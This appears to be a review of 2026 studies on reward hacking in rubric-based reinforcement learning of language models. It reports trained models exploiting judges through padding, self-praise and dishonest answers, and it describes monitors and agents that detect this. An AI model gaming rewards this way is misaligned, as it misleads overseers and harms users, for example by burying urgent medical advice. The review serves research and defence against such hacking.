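*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a better check because it uses physicians' criteria that played no part in training. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's usual criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the separate criteria, which concern whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Length alone doesn't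 explain the fall, because cutting the answers by 42% did not change the score.

The researchers also had two judges compare answers with no rubric at all. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

In medicine, training made the answers worse according to both judges and by the physicians' criteria, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not physicians, applied those criteria. In science, the two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts without a rubric, so such verdicts can't serve as the standard there. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained model. Rubric training therefore doesn't always make answers worse, and the clearest evidence of harm comes from medicine.

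Mahmoud and colleagues show that a model can exploit a rubric. They didn't train a model on the verdicts of a judge without one, so their results don't show whether a rubric makes a judge easier or harder to exploit.

### Criteria that can't make up for one another

In a weighted sum, as with the shop's twelve-item checklist, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the verdicts were combined. When the criteria were grouped and credit required meeting every criterion in a group, the model recovered a third of what it had lost on the physicians' criteria. When the judge scored the whole list at once, the model recovered nearly 40%.

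The paper's own method, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups and gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and on the usual criteria from 31.9 to about 35. That recovers about as much of the loss as having the judge score the whole list at once, but the model still scores far below the untrained model's 54.1.

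The researchers also saw the problem before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

| Edit | Ordinary weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point. By that standard, deleting the most important advice barely lowered the reward under the ordinary sum. The drop was only slightly larger under ProRubric, which may help explain why that method recovered so little of the loss.

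*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that interpret images, uses a veto. If the judge confirms one serious fault, the answer loses all the credit it earned from the other criteria. In the earlier example, the padded answer would get 0, but so would the short answer if the judge wrongly flagged it. Each false alarm therefore does more harm under a veto.

### Planted weaknesses and early warnings

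Reward hacking is hard to study in real training because nobody knows exactly which weakness the model is exploiting or when it began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known weakness to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when training began to increase the bonus instead of the quality of the answers.

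This happened in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The model took longest to exploit self-praise, which at first was more common in bad answers than in good ones. Self-praise also did the most damage. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The experiment shows how a model exploits a weakness, but because the bonus was large and reliable, it doesn't show how often ordinary judges have a weakness this easy to exploit.

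Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent to find the start of the hacking from training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, suggested what had changed, and checked the idea by counting. The best version found the hacking in all six runs and placed its start within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read each step in isolation, missed it in three of the six. But every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

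Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. At each check, the model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and in the medical run with the weak judge, both indicated step 250 as the best place to stop. The measure can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things, because the answers it relies on were written to satisfy that rubric.

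### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the rubric less predictable. At each training step, a program ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, the same ones for all answers to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then works only some of the time.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the trained models' answers to new questions. The table shows Claude's average scores, out of 100, late in training.

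| Model and field | No dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score here, but the gains in medicine are small, and nearly every setup was run only once. The 4B medical model with 50% dropout was the only one run twice, and its score fell from 26.2 to 23.1 on the second run, which erases the gain. The larger gains in science are more convincing.

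Dropping similar criteria together raised the scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs. In the medical tests with the 8B model, dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the score slightly, as did giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in each group.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, compared with 57.4 late in training with dropout. A developer who could recognise the peak would therefore gain more by stopping training there than by using dropout, though recognising it requires a second judge or a warning sign like the one from Scale AI.

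The method also can't add a penalty that the criteria lack. If a program randomly ignores two of the five "mentions X" criteria, the padded answer still scores 1.0 every time, and the short one still averages 0.6.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes in advance. In *Rubric Armor*, by a different group (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks, and a fourth checks the revision. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, and the revised one also checks the location.

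The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs. The repaired rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The attacks need to include an actual answer, because the average was only 71.7% when the attacking model just described possible faults. On one set of tests, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain didn't come from much longer rubrics.

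Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also led on every measure that corrected for length or formatting, which suggests they weren't simply padding their answers. This evidence about hacking is indirect, because the study didn't track whether training rewards and a stronger judge's scores diverged. A model in training may also find tricks that the attacking model never tried.

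### Predicting which loophole a model will find

A judge may have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that exploitation depends on how often the model already produces a certain kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. They call this product the exposure. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, the model gets about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. If 1% are of another kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, it gets about 2.3. The first kind should take over sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

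The 36 main runs trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven judges. The judges compared each answer with the correct one, so the runs tested reference answers rather than rubrics. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure took over first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted which kind took over first in only 6.

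A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict this kind of weakness. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs, but one with 0.933 accuracy in only one. Blocking one kind of exploit also helped little. In two further runs, a rule rejected the kind of answer that had taken over before, but another kind took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

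Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model these bad answers before training, because it almost never produced them by itself. Only 19 of about 175,000 ordinary answers were of the 14 known kinds, and the model exploited nothing in the runs without this preparation. The method can therefore rank known loopholes but not find new ones. It might also work for a rubric, where a developer could count how often a model's early answers receive credit for content they lack, but this study didn't test that.

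### Checking a rubric after an edit

Whoever can edit the rubric can change what the judge rewards. According to *When Rubrics Backfire*, rubric edits that passed benchmark checks lowered judges' accuracy outside those benchmarks by up to 27.9%. The bias also carried over to models trained on those judges' verdicts. An edit can have these effects even if nobody intends them.

An overall benchmark score can hide such a change, just as it can hide subtle failures, because too few cases are affected. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 cases, and 30 of them resemble the work the judge will actually do. If an edit lowers accuracy on those 30 from 80% to 50%, the judge makes nine more errors, and the overall score falls by 0.9 points. Nobody would notice that drop, because the overall score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

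A developer therefore needs to test each edit on cases from the rubric's intended use and compare the old and new verdicts case by case. Changes that mostly go in one direction, or favour one kind of answer, deserve attention even if the total stays the same. The test cases should also include answers built to exploit the rubric, such as padded answers and answers with the required content removed, because ordinary outputs may contain few of them. If the rubric supplies a training reward, it makes sense to control who can edit it as carefully as who can edit the training code.

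Estimates of how easily a model can exploit a rubric also depend on the test. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested model-written rubrics on tasks that can't be completed from the evidence provided, so an honest answer has to admit this. On 45 of the tasks, even the best rubric generator's criteria rewarded a dishonest answer 36% of the time, while criteria based on a statement of which claims the evidence allowed never did. But the measured rate for one generator rose from 33% to 76% when the researchers changed only how they checked for exploitation, keeping the rubrics, the answers and the judge's scores the same. Developers can therefore compare an old rubric with a new one only if they check both in the same way.
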